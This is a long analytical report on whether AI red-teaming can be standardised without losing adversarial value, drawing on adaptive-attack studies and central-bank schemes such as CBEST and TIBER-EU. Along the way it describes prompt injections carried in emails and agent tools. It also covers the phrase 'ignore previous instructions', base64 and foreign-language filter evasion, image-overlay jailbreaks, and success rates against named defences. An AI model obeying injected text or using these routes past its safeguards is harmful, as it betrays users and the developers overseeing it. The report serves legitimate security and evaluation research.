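# Whether adversarial red-teaming can be standardized without losing its adversarial value

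## What red-teaming is, and which parts of it a standard could fix

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission, as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses and test its defences. Armies do this to their own plans, companies pay specialists to do it to their computer networks, and AI developers do it to their models before release. Governments have started to ask for it too, and they want repeatable results. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to use both standardised protocols and adversarial testing. These requirements are in tension because a standardised test stays the same from one system to the next, and a real attacker looks for whatever stays the same and works around it.

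### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government with the Soviet Union as red and the United States as blue. Defenders are still called "the blue team".

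Red-teaming entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified systems. The official US definition, reproduced in the *red team* glossary entry of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an authorised group that emulates a potential adversary to show both what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. A red team therefore tests a system's defenders as well as the system.

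Red-teaming of AI came later. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how people might abuse AI, suggested red-team exercises for AI, and Microsoft set up its own AI red team the same year. The practice stayed fairly obscure until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then, and in October 2023 a US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found this definition strikingly vague. It leaves open which flaws to look for, who should look for them, what resources they should have, and what should happen to the findings. The US government has since rescinded the order, but NIST (2025) kept nearly the same wording in the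 glossary of its guide to attacks on machine-learning systems.

Majumdar and colleagues see red-teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that should begin before development, with the question of whether a project needs AI at all. They complain that AI companies have reduced it to testing finished models. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, treat emulating an adversary as its defining feature. Their narrower definition is the one that matters for standards, because a fixed test might stop emulating an adversary.

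### How it differs from a penetration test and from a benchmark

In a penetration test, authorised testers mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network (roughly the definition in University at Albany, 2019). If a bank had a new payments website, penetration testers would attack the website and list the holes they found. A red team might get a broader instruction, such as "find a way to move money out", and could phish an employee, talk its way into a branch or ignore the website altogether. The bank's security staff might or might not notice. The penetration test is usually narrower, though the boundary is blurry in practice and people often use one name for the other.

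A benchmark is a fixed list of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on many models to compare them. AdvBench, a common safety benchmark, is a list of 520 harmful requests. A researcher sends each one to a model and counts how often it complies. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's team tested whether a new language model could run scams. The testers had no ready-made list, so they wrote a prompt that got the model to adopt the goal of scamming someone, gave it some persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech software so that it could speak with a victim. One of the paper's eight lessons is that "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking", on the ground that benchmarks measure notions of harm that people already have.

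### The vocabulary of an attack

An example from the same paper illustrates most of the terms. An AI assistant summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends the user an email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link. If the assistant obeys, the user sees the link in a summary they have good reason to trust.

This is a prompt injection. It works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the untrusted email as one stream of text and often fails to tell them apart. NIST calls a prompt injection indirect when, as here, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read, and direct when the attacker is the user.

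A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account controls that a developer uses against misuse. Microsoft's testers found a simple jailbreak for a model that accepts text and images. The model usually refused to produce illegal content when they asked in text, but it often complied when they overlaid similar instructions on a picture. A jailbreak is universal if it works across most forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works once.

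Whether this should worry the developer depends on who is attacking. A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill, time and money they have. NIST's guide sorts attackers in a similar way, by their goals, their capabilities (from sending queries, through planting documents, to altering the model itself) and their knowledge of how the model works inside. For the email assistant, a reasonable threat model is a scammer of modest skill who wants clicks, can send email to anyone, and has never seen the model's code. If the attacker were an intelligence service with a stolen copy of the model and a year to work on it, the same product would need a very different test.

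A fixed attack set is a list of attacks that the testers choose before the test and apply unchanged to every system. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or revises after studying the defence it must beat. Suppose a fixed set contains 200 emails with hidden instructions, all in plain English, and the vendor installs a filter that catches phrases like "ignore previous instructions", so all 200 emails fail. A scammer who notices the filter might translate the instruction into a less common language or write it in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. NIST lists both as known ways past a model's safety training.

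Novelty alone does not make an attack adaptive, because a generator can keep producing new prompts without adapting them to the filter being tested. There is still good reason to refresh a test. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a tool called ASTRAL that writes test prompts automatically and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test suites did.

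Somebody then has to decide whether each attempt worked. The judge is the person or program that does this, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

An attack success rate is less exact than it looks. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, describe a model that, when asked for fake news, wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A judge that only searches for phrases of refusal counts this as a successful attack, while a human reader may well say that it could not plausibly harm anyone. When they ran eight automated judges over identical replies from two models under one attack, the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Their hand labels, from a single annotator, gave 4.2% for one model and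 5.0% for the other. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker, though only one of those two gaps survived statistical correction.

The choice of attempts matters as much as the judge. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a success rate describes one session and may not reproduce, since the same model can answer the same input differently. They add that probes unrelated to an application's purpose can distort its score. So when a vendor reports a success rate of 2%, readers need to know which attempts it covers and who or what judged them.

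### Discovery and measurement

An organisation can hire a red team for two different jobs, discovery and measurement. Discovery means finding weaknesses the defenders did not know about. Measurement means estimating how well a system resists a given kind of attacker, for instance by the attack success rate or the hours a skilled person needs to break in.

The question bank that Feffer and colleagues proposed in 2024 for planning red-teaming exercises reflects the split between discovery and measurement. A team may want to illustrate a handful of possible weaknesses or search for a broad range of them, which are both forms of discovery. Or it may want to assess one specific risk, such as a model divulging a recipe for explosives, which is closer to measurement. Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasize discovery. They argue that benchmarks make it easy to compare models on common data, whereas red-teaming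 takes much more human effort but can find new categories of harm. Even so, they also do measurement, using automated tools to estimate how likely a given failure is to recur.

Discovery and measurement reward different behaviour. In discovery, one new finding is a success, there is no success rate to calculate, and finding the same thing again next month is worth very little. Measurement benefits from repetition, because a number that changes with every tester is useless for comparison. When organisers mix the two without saying so, testers drift towards whatever is counted. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept probing the same risk area because harmful outputs came easily there. That is a sensible way to collect successes, but the developer was probably learning nothing after the first few.

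Adversarial value, which a standard might destroy, is what a test reveals that the defender did not already know, together with how well the test predicts what a motivated attacker would achieve.

None of the 200 emails succeeds against the new filter. The result is repeatable and easy to compare, but it has almost no adversarial value, because the vendor already knew about those emails and the scammer will not send them. If a skilled tester spends a week with the assistant and no script and finds a new way in, she has clearly discovered something. What her week predicts about real attackers is less clear, because it depends on how closely her time and access match theirs. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses open to people with more time, resources or luck. The defender can tell at once whether a finding is new, but can learn only later, if ever, whether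 the test correctly predicted real attacks, so most of the evidence on its predictive value is indirect.

### Six elements that a standard could fix

People who argue about standardising red-teaming often mean different things by it. A standard could fix at least six elements of a red-team exercise, and fixing means something different for each.

1. The process is the sequence of steps: who authorises the test, how it begins and ends, what the testers may not touch, who repairs the damage. Standardising it means prescribing the steps without prescribing what the testers do inside them. Cyber red teams already work under written rules of engagement. AI teams seem to be far behind, as Sinha and colleagues found no pre-engagement stage in any of the 99 AI red-teaming papers they considered.

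2. The scope and threat model settle which system is under attack and by what kind of attacker. A standard could merely oblige testers to write a threat model down, or it could dictate one and make every system face the same imaginary attacker. The first is paperwork. Dictating the attacker makes results easier to compare and leaves out every attacker whom the standard's drafters failed to imagine.

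3. The testers are the people, and increasingly the programs, that carry out the attack. Here standardising means setting qualifications, and it can leave their conduct almost entirely alone.

4. The attacks are what the testers actually try. In the strictest version the standard is a fixed attack set. Looser versions would fix a budget of time or queries, or name families of technique that every test must include. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, argue that methods built for scale rely on broad, predefined strategies and give up adaptation to the particular system, which is the worry about this element in a sentence.

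5. The scoring covers the judge, the definition of success and the threshold. Standardising it means that everyone uses the same ruler. At present they don't: of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. A common ruler doesn't tell testers how to attack, although a developer who knows the judge in advance could tune a model to satisfy it.

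6. The reporting is what the team writes down and who gets to read it. A standard here would be a template plus rules on disclosure. Feffer and colleagues looked at six well-known exercises in their 2024 survey and found that the developers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three.

Practice varies on nearly all of these. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods. They found that engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and write-ups ranged from free-form notes to mandatory templates. Some of that variety is useful, but some is just disorder. Bullwinkel and colleagues list how far to standardise as an open question. They want organisations to be able to communicate their methods and findings clearly, but they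 think individual frameworks are often too restrictive.

Separating these elements makes the disagreement easier to handle, because someone can consistently want a strict standard for reporting and none for the attacks. The rest of the report uses the same six elements, about which there are four competing views. The first is that a fixed procedure cannot replace an attacker, because defenders will prepare for whatever the procedure contains. The second is that a standard can fix the process while leaving the attack free, as in CBEST and TIBER-EU, the central banks' schemes for attacking live financial institutions. The third is to certify the testers instead of the test through accreditation, in which an outside body formally recognizes that a firm or person is competent to do the work. The fourth comes from people who have to choose between systems. Results mean little to them unless they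 can compare them, which pushes a standard towards fixing the attacks and the scoring as well.

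## The case that a fixed procedure cannot stand in for an attacker

People who hold this view object to fixing the attacks. They can accept a standard for the paperwork around a test. Their argument has three steps:

1. Developers build defences with known attacks in view. A filter trained on old jailbreaks is the plainest example.
2. Real attackers arrive after the defence is in place, so they can probe it and change their approach.
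3. A system that withstands a fixed attack set may therefore still fall to a real attacker, and its score on the set overstates its safety.

A real attacker with the same access can try everything in a fixed set of attacks and more, so the set's success rate should, if anything, understate hers. A regulator could ignore a gap of two percentage points. But if the set almost never broke a system that a real attacker could break almost every time, the score would be worse than no score, because people would rely on it. Logic alone can't establish the size of the gap, and most of the research below measures it.

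Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set a strict standard for adaptive attacks. Only the threat model may limit the attacker, and if the defender changes the defence after an attack, it has to be attacked again. They compare a final adaptive attack to the test data that machine-learning researchers hold back during training. If the defender knows the attacks beforehand, they are no longer a fair test of the defence.

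### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

The evidence first came from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Around 2013, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who can see inside the model usually finds such a change by using the gradient, which describes how a small change in each pixel affects the model's error. She nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

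By 2018 researchers routinely tested new defences against attacks of this kind, and some defences seemed to resist them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their defences could withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none provided a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model much harder to fool. The standard attack therefore failed, and the developers counted this as a success for the defence. Athalye and colleagues used attacks that approximated the missing gradient or averaged over a defence's randomness, and broke six of the seven completely and one partly while staying within the limits set in each defence's own paper.

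One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its developers attacked it using a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and the model still classified 32.8% of pictures correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging over random patterns, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

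The argument doesn't imply that every defence will fail, since two survived. It's telling that both used adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. The better one kept 47% accuracy under attack.

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences that came with such a test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from three top conferences and defeated them all. Many developers had treated the adaptive attack as a fixed procedure, reusing one that had beaten an earlier defence without asking how it should change for their own.

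One of the thirteen defences paired a classifier with a set of detectors, one for each possible label, and rejected a picture if the detector for the predicted label flagged it. Tramèr and colleagues thought that its developers had done everything right, and expected it to hold. They eventually noticed that the developers' own attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong labels at once, although an attacker only has to fool the detector for the wrong label that the classifier predicts. This small correction cut the defence's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. It's hard to see how anyone writing a general test procedure in advance would have included it.

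"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) broke all thirteen defences it examined, but concluded that no single strategy would have beaten them all and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Its reason is an informal "no-free-lunch" principle that for any proposed attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. It therefore asks readers not to copy its attacks as templates. Tramèr et al. chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences in general would fall.

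People still turn advice for attackers into tests for defenders to pass. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than a many-step one, and cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. Four years later, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reported a trend of treating the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences obfuscate gradients without showing the signs.

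### Language models and agents

Defences for language models seem to be repeating this history. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing practice is now worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago, because developers commonly reuse a fixed collection of old jailbreaks or run a generic attack program without adapting it. The paper examines twelve defences of four types: added instructions that remind the model what the user asked for, training on known attacks, filters around the model, and secret checks that an injected instruction should trip.

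Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, using whichever method they thought most likely to work against each. The methods were a program that follows gradients, a program that learns by trial and error, a language model that rewrites promising attempts, and human contestants. The researchers checked the successes by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For one defence, which trains the model on known prompt injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

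Nasr and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo are the easiest to interpret. AgentDojo is a public test environment from ETH Zurich in which an AI agent does office chores with simulated tools and encounters planted instructions along the way. It comes with a fixed attack template. The table gives the attack success rates for two models, first with the template and then with Nasr and colleagues' rewriting program.

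| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
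| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

(For Protect AI they left out tasks that the filter made impossible.)

Against GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template has a 0% success rate in every row, including the one with no defence. A buyer who saw only that column would conclude that the model needed no protection and that the seven products were equally good. But the search succeeds against the unprotected model three times out of four, and its success rate varies quite a lot between products. Spotlighting lowers the rate to 47%, though Nasr and colleagues expect a bigger budget to raise it again. PIGuard looks like the best filter for Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, so some of its resistance may just be unhelpfulness.

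The study also included a contest with more than 500 participants and cash prizes. In the 29 scenarios where people could be compared with the search program, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favored the people, who had many independent tries at a scenario while the program had one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

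Companies often keep their safeguards secret, but this doesn't seem to restore the value of a fixed test. The contestants didn't know which defences they faced, or whether there were any, and they still got through. In a separate test of MELON on another model, the search program succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy helped a little. An attacker who can submit attempts and watch what happens seems to learn most of what she needs.

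The study has limits. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers large computing resources because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how hard that was. They accept that filters block some unsophisticated attacks, so a fixed set of attacks may predict fairly well what a lazy attacker would achieve. They also left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Those defences would have succeeded automatically in most of the chosen scenarios, though they suit only a limited range of tasks.

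Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three big studies so far and Florian Tramèr of two, so a result from another group is valuable. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on an agent running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agent hijacking is indirect prompt injection against an AI that can act, for example by sending emails or running code. The new Sonnet resisted the known AgentDojo attacks much better than its predecessor, so Anthropic had clearly made progress on a fixed test.

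CAISI then organised a red-team exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The team wrote new attacks for this model using a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tested them on tasks it had set aside. The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, although the team had not designed them for those environments.

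The team scored its attacks on held-out tasks, so the results can't be explained by tuning the attacks to the test questions. The exact figures shouldn't be generalized far, since they come from one model and one test environment. Still, the comparison is about as well controlled as any in this literature, because only the attacks changed.

CAISI also found that attackers may succeed by repeating an attack rather than devising a new one. On five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% when the team tried each attack once to 80% when it tried each one 25 times. A test that allows only one attempt at each item therefore makes any system that real attackers can try repeatedly look safer than it is.

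The largest recent contest, run by the red-teaming company Gray Swan, supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models without the user noticing, and that they succeeded at least once against every model. That is unsurprising given so many attempts. A company choosing between these models would need to know how often the attacks on each one succeeded and under what conditions.

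### AutoAttack, a fixed test that worked

The best evidence against this argument comes from the field that produced it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) made the same complaint, that developers kept publishing defences that later broke. Testing guidelines already existed, but Croce and Hein found that even developers who tried to follow them made mistakes, so they proposed a procedure that requires no decisions from the tester.

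The procedure, AutoAttack, runs four attacks one after another. Two follow the gradient and choose their own step sizes. One looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The last uses random search instead of gradients, which makes it useful against models whose gradients are masked. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of these models, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer to the same image. For 48 of the 49, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One model fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, the measured and reported accuracies differed by 0.03 points.

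Croce and Hein ran a fixed procedure with the same settings on all of these models, and it beat the developers' own testing almost every time. This is evidence against the view that fixed procedures are useless.

This is partly because AutoAttack fixes the search procedure but not what it finds. It computes new altered images for each model from that model's own responses, whereas a fixed list like AdvBench does not adapt to the model. A standard that prescribed a search procedure would lose much less adversarial value than one that prescribed a list.

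The mathematics of the problem also helps. Take a classifier f, a picture x with the correct label y, and a measure d of how far apart two pictures are. The threat model lets the attacker submit any picture z within a distance ε of x. In a common setting, she may change no pixel's colour values by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Then:

robust accuracy = share of pictures x for which f(z) = y for every z with d(x, z) ≤ ε

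Testers can't check every altered picture the limit allows, so they run attacks and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the model's true accuracy under attack, and adding another attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If two laboratories test the same model on the same pictures within the same limit and get 50% and 40%, the lower figure is closer to the true one, whichever method produced it.

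The limit on the pictures can't be the whole explanation. The defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, and all thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke, operated under similar limits and had withstood standard attacks. Tramèr and colleagues compared their attacks with Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, which was already available. Of four defences that both teams had tested, AutoAttack only partly broke two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues also noted that AutoAttack can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. Croce and Hein had claimed only that it should be the minimal test for a new defence.

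AutoAttack is also reliable because the defences it has to face are restricted. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a public leaderboard that excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run their own optimisation process before answering. Such designs often make the standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust, and testing them properly takes custom attacks that, in the paper's words, "can hardly be standardized". Croce and colleagues preferred a reliable ranking of some defences to an unreliable ranking of all of them, and promised to relax the rules once somebody finds a standard test that can handle the excluded models.

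RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard shows the best known result next to AutoAttack's. It flags models whose robustness AutoAttack may overestimate, and the organisers then run adaptive attacks on them and invite others to do the same. They have also said that they will replace AutoAttack if a better general attack is found. For the top three models on one leaderboard in 2021, the two results differed by at most 0.06 points. This small gap appears to be only weak support for the fixed test, because the stronger attacks came from the models' own developers, who had little incentive to expose weaknesses.

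An earlier project, RobustML, had no fixed test and relied entirely on outsiders to submit attacks. Too few did, and by 2020 it no longer gave a full picture of the field. This seems to me the most practical argument for having some fixed component, because an open call for attacks tests nothing if nobody responds. RobustBench has lasted much better. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models give up, still calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

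### Whether language models could have an AutoAttack

Language models lack most of what made AutoAttack work. There is no agreed distance between an innocent request and a jailbreak, and no equivalent of the 8 steps in 255. An attacker can write at any length, invent a story, change language or spread a request over several messages. An image classifier's label can be checked against the correct one, but somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Nasr and colleagues make the same contrast, saying that the image research had strong automated attacks and clean definitions, while testing language models has more in common with ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for each target.

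Automated attackers also exploit loose definitions of success. In one experiment, an attacking program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. This worked because language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score revealed nothing about the defence. If a standard fixed the scoring rule and left the search to a program, someone would still have to check for results like this.

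Some defences also don't fit standard tests. AI companies often put a filter in front of a chatbot, and AutoAttack can't handle filters directly because they are detectors. Most chatbots also vary their answers to the same question, and RobustBench excludes models that behave randomly. A leaderboard for AI products with similar entry rules would probably have to exclude most of them.

Even so, the claim of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks now looks too strong. The rewriting program behind the table above is a general procedure that Nasr and colleagues didn't tune for each defence. Limited to 800 attempts per scenario, it succeeded more than 80% of the time against most combinations of model and defence. A standard could specify something like it, and testers would learn far more than they would from a fixed template. But the program failed in about nine of the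 29 scenarios where people got in, so a system that passed could still be open to a crowd of motivated humans. Nasr and colleagues also warn developers against treating such attacks as a target to defend against, and naming one in a standard would make it a target.

### What a benchmark leaves out

AutoAttack was possible because its attacks may change each pixel only slightly, a limit that real attackers don't observe. Bullwinkel and colleagues, from Microsoft's red team, cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a machine-learning phishing detector. The people behind the pages had cropped images, masked parts of them and stretched company logos. The pixel limit rules out all of these changes, so a classifier could score well under AutoAttack and still miss phishing pages.

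This is one reason Microsoft's team insists that red-teaming is not benchmarking. Another is that attackers target whole products. In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a little-used language to discover an application's internal functions, then used another injection to make the model write a script that ran them, and extracted private user data. A test that sends prompts to the model alone can't find a weakness that depends on the functions and data around the model.

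A list of attacks that suits one system can also be pointless for another. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models often understand instructions in base64 while smaller ones may not. Testing a small model with encoded attacks would probably be a waste of effort, since it would pass only because it couldn't read them. They advise testers to begin with the harm a particular use could cause and work backwards to the attacks. One model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patient records in another, and those uses need different tests.

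This evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence because Microsoft's team describes its own experience, from more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and doesn't measure what a benchmark would have found in the same products. Testing so many products entirely by hand was impractical, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that automates parts of the work and leaves the judgement to people.

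It is less dismissive of benchmarks than the slogan suggests. When the red team finds a new kind of harm, it also builds probes to measure that harm. Those probes can then serve as a fixed test for later models, at least until developers start designing models with the probes in mind.

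## The case for fixing the process and leaving the attack free: CBEST and TIBER-EU

A red-teaming standard can specify the process without prescribing the attacks. Central banks have tested commercial banks this way for more than a decade. They decide in advance who takes part, who approves what, which reports the parties write and how long the attack lasts, then let the testers work out how to break in. The defenders have no list of attacks to prepare for, and the regulator can repeat the procedure at the next bank.

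The two best-known schemes are CBEST and TIBER-EU. Both prescribe threat-led penetration tests, which are red-team tests of a live organisation using scenarios built from intelligence about its likely attackers. UK regulators have used CBEST since 2014, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024) explains to participating firms how it works. TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming) is a common scheme for European authorities, and the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) contains its current rules.

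### The central banks' argument

The ECB considers ordinary penetration tests useful but too narrow to show how a whole bank would cope with a determined attacker, who can exploit a careless employee, a weak procedure and an unpatched server in the same attack. The damage also depends on the bank's defenders, because a break-in they notice within an hour does much less harm than one they never see. The ECB therefore wants testers to attack the live bank with the methods of real criminals and spies, without telling its defenders.

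Central banks standardised these tests because several national authorities wanted them, and a bank operating in six countries could have faced six incompatible schemes. Under TIBER-EU, an authority in one country can accept a test supervised by an authority in another. The accepting authority has to trust that the supervising one made sure the test was done properly, but it doesn't need every bank to face the same attack. The central banks can therefore standardise much of the process without standardising the attack.

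CBEST's rules require the attack to differ from bank to bank. The Bank of England wants a "golden thread" running through each test, connecting every step the testers take to a plausible threat and to a service whose failure would hurt customers or the economy. A bank that wants to do well can therefore do little to prepare except practise defending itself.

The Bank of England calls CBEST "a guiding framework rather than a detailed prescriptive methodology". Its guide suggests about six weeks for setting up the test, ten for intelligence, 14 for the attack and four for closing, and says the average project takes nine to 12 months. It tells banks not to treat these figures as a preset plan, because that could limit the test, and to allow for a longer attack if the agreed scope needs one.

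### From supervisory tool to legal duty

CBEST is part of the UK regulators' ordinary supervision. The Prudential Regulation Authority (a part of the Bank of England) and the Financial Conduct Authority regularly agree on a list of firms to test. A firm can also ask for a test, and the regulators can request one after an incident.

Authorities can choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, and those that do publish their own national versions, such as TIBER-NL in the Netherlands and TIBER-DE in Germany. Many large financial firms in the EU, however, must now be tested. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, sets rules for how financial firms should withstand computer failures and attacks. Its Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires the firms that authorities select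 to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though an authority can ask a firm to test more or less often, depending on its risks and circumstances. The smallest firms are exempt.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the technical rules on how authorities select firms, when a firm may use its own staff as testers, the scope and method of each phase, the repairs after the test, and the cooperation between authorities that mutual recognition depends on. The ECB built DORA's testing requirements into the 2025 edition of TIBER-EU, so a bank that completes a TIBER test should also meet its legal duty under DORA, provided it satisfies its own authority's formal demands.

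A bank that volunteers for testing presumably wants to learn something, but a bank that is legally required to take part may mainly want the certificate, so the procedure now has to work for both.

### One bank's test from start to finish

A hypothetical European bank processes payments for its own customers and several smaller banks. Its national central bank selects it for a TIBER test and notifies it in a confidential letter. The parties must use a code name in their documents, so they call the bank "Heron".

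The central bank appoints a test manager, who guides the test and checks that it follows the rules. Heron is responsible for running the test and for any damage. It forms a control team, a few people who know about the test and manage its risks. Some of them must be at the top of Heron's chain for reporting security incidents, so that if the security staff catch the testers and want to call the police, someone can stop them without explaining why to the whole department. Everyone else at Heron, along with the staff of its outside suppliers, belongs to the blue team and isn't told about the test.

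Heron has three months from the letter to deliver a project plan and six months to define the scope. It lists its critical or important functions, those whose disruption would seriously damage its finances, its services or its ability to comply with the law. The ECB suggests listing at most ten. Heron includes payments, online banking and card processing, and must explain any critical function it leaves out. For each system behind these functions, it sets at least one "flag", a goal the testers must try to reach. For payments, the flag might be to create a false payment order and bring it to the point of release. The testers may enter through any part of Heron's network, so the flag doesn't restrict their route. Heron's board should approve the scope, and the test manager validates it.

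Heron also hires one outside company to gather intelligence and, except in unusual cases, another to attack. Both must meet minimum requirements for skill and experience.

The intelligence company then spends four to six weeks studying Heron as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble Heron's, vulnerable software, revealing posts by employees and stolen data for sale. Where relevant, it also looks for ways into the buildings. It profiles the groups most likely to attack Heron and asks what they would want. Heron provides an overview of the systems in scope and examples of recent attacks, because an outsider would struggle to learn these in a few weeks.

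The company offers a long list of scenarios, and the head of Heron's control team chooses at least three, with advice from the testers on which ones they can carry out and comments from the test manager. Together, the chosen scenarios must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. Heron might choose a criminal gang that shuts down the payment servers, a state-backed group that quietly alters payment records, and a malicious employee of a software supplier who copies customer files.

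One of the three scenarios doesn't have to be based on intelligence about known attackers. The ECB calls this "scenario-X" and intends it for methods that experts expect but nobody has used yet, or for an attack that matters to a particular bank for some other reason. Heron's testers might propose getting in through its new building-management system, which no known group has tried. If Heron doesn't choose a scenario-X at the start, the control team, testers and test manager can agree to convert an existing scenario into one during the attack.

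The testers spend another two or three weeks writing a red-team test plan. It describes each imagined attacker, the flags, the expected routes, the schedule, and which techniques the testers may and may not use. It also covers the risks to Heron and the help the testers expect to need. The control team and the test manager must both approve it.

Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers start by phishing Heron's staff, who report the emails. The ECB writes that the attack scenarios "are not a prescriptive playbook", and that testers who meet an obstacle should find another way to the flag, as an advanced attacker would. Heron's testers read a job advertisement that names its remote-access software, ring the helpdesk pretending to be a new employee, and obtain a password. They then move from one computer to another until they find an administrator's credentials in a spreadsheet.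 At least once a week, they tell the control team and the test manager what they have done and what they plan next. The ECB recommends daily contact.

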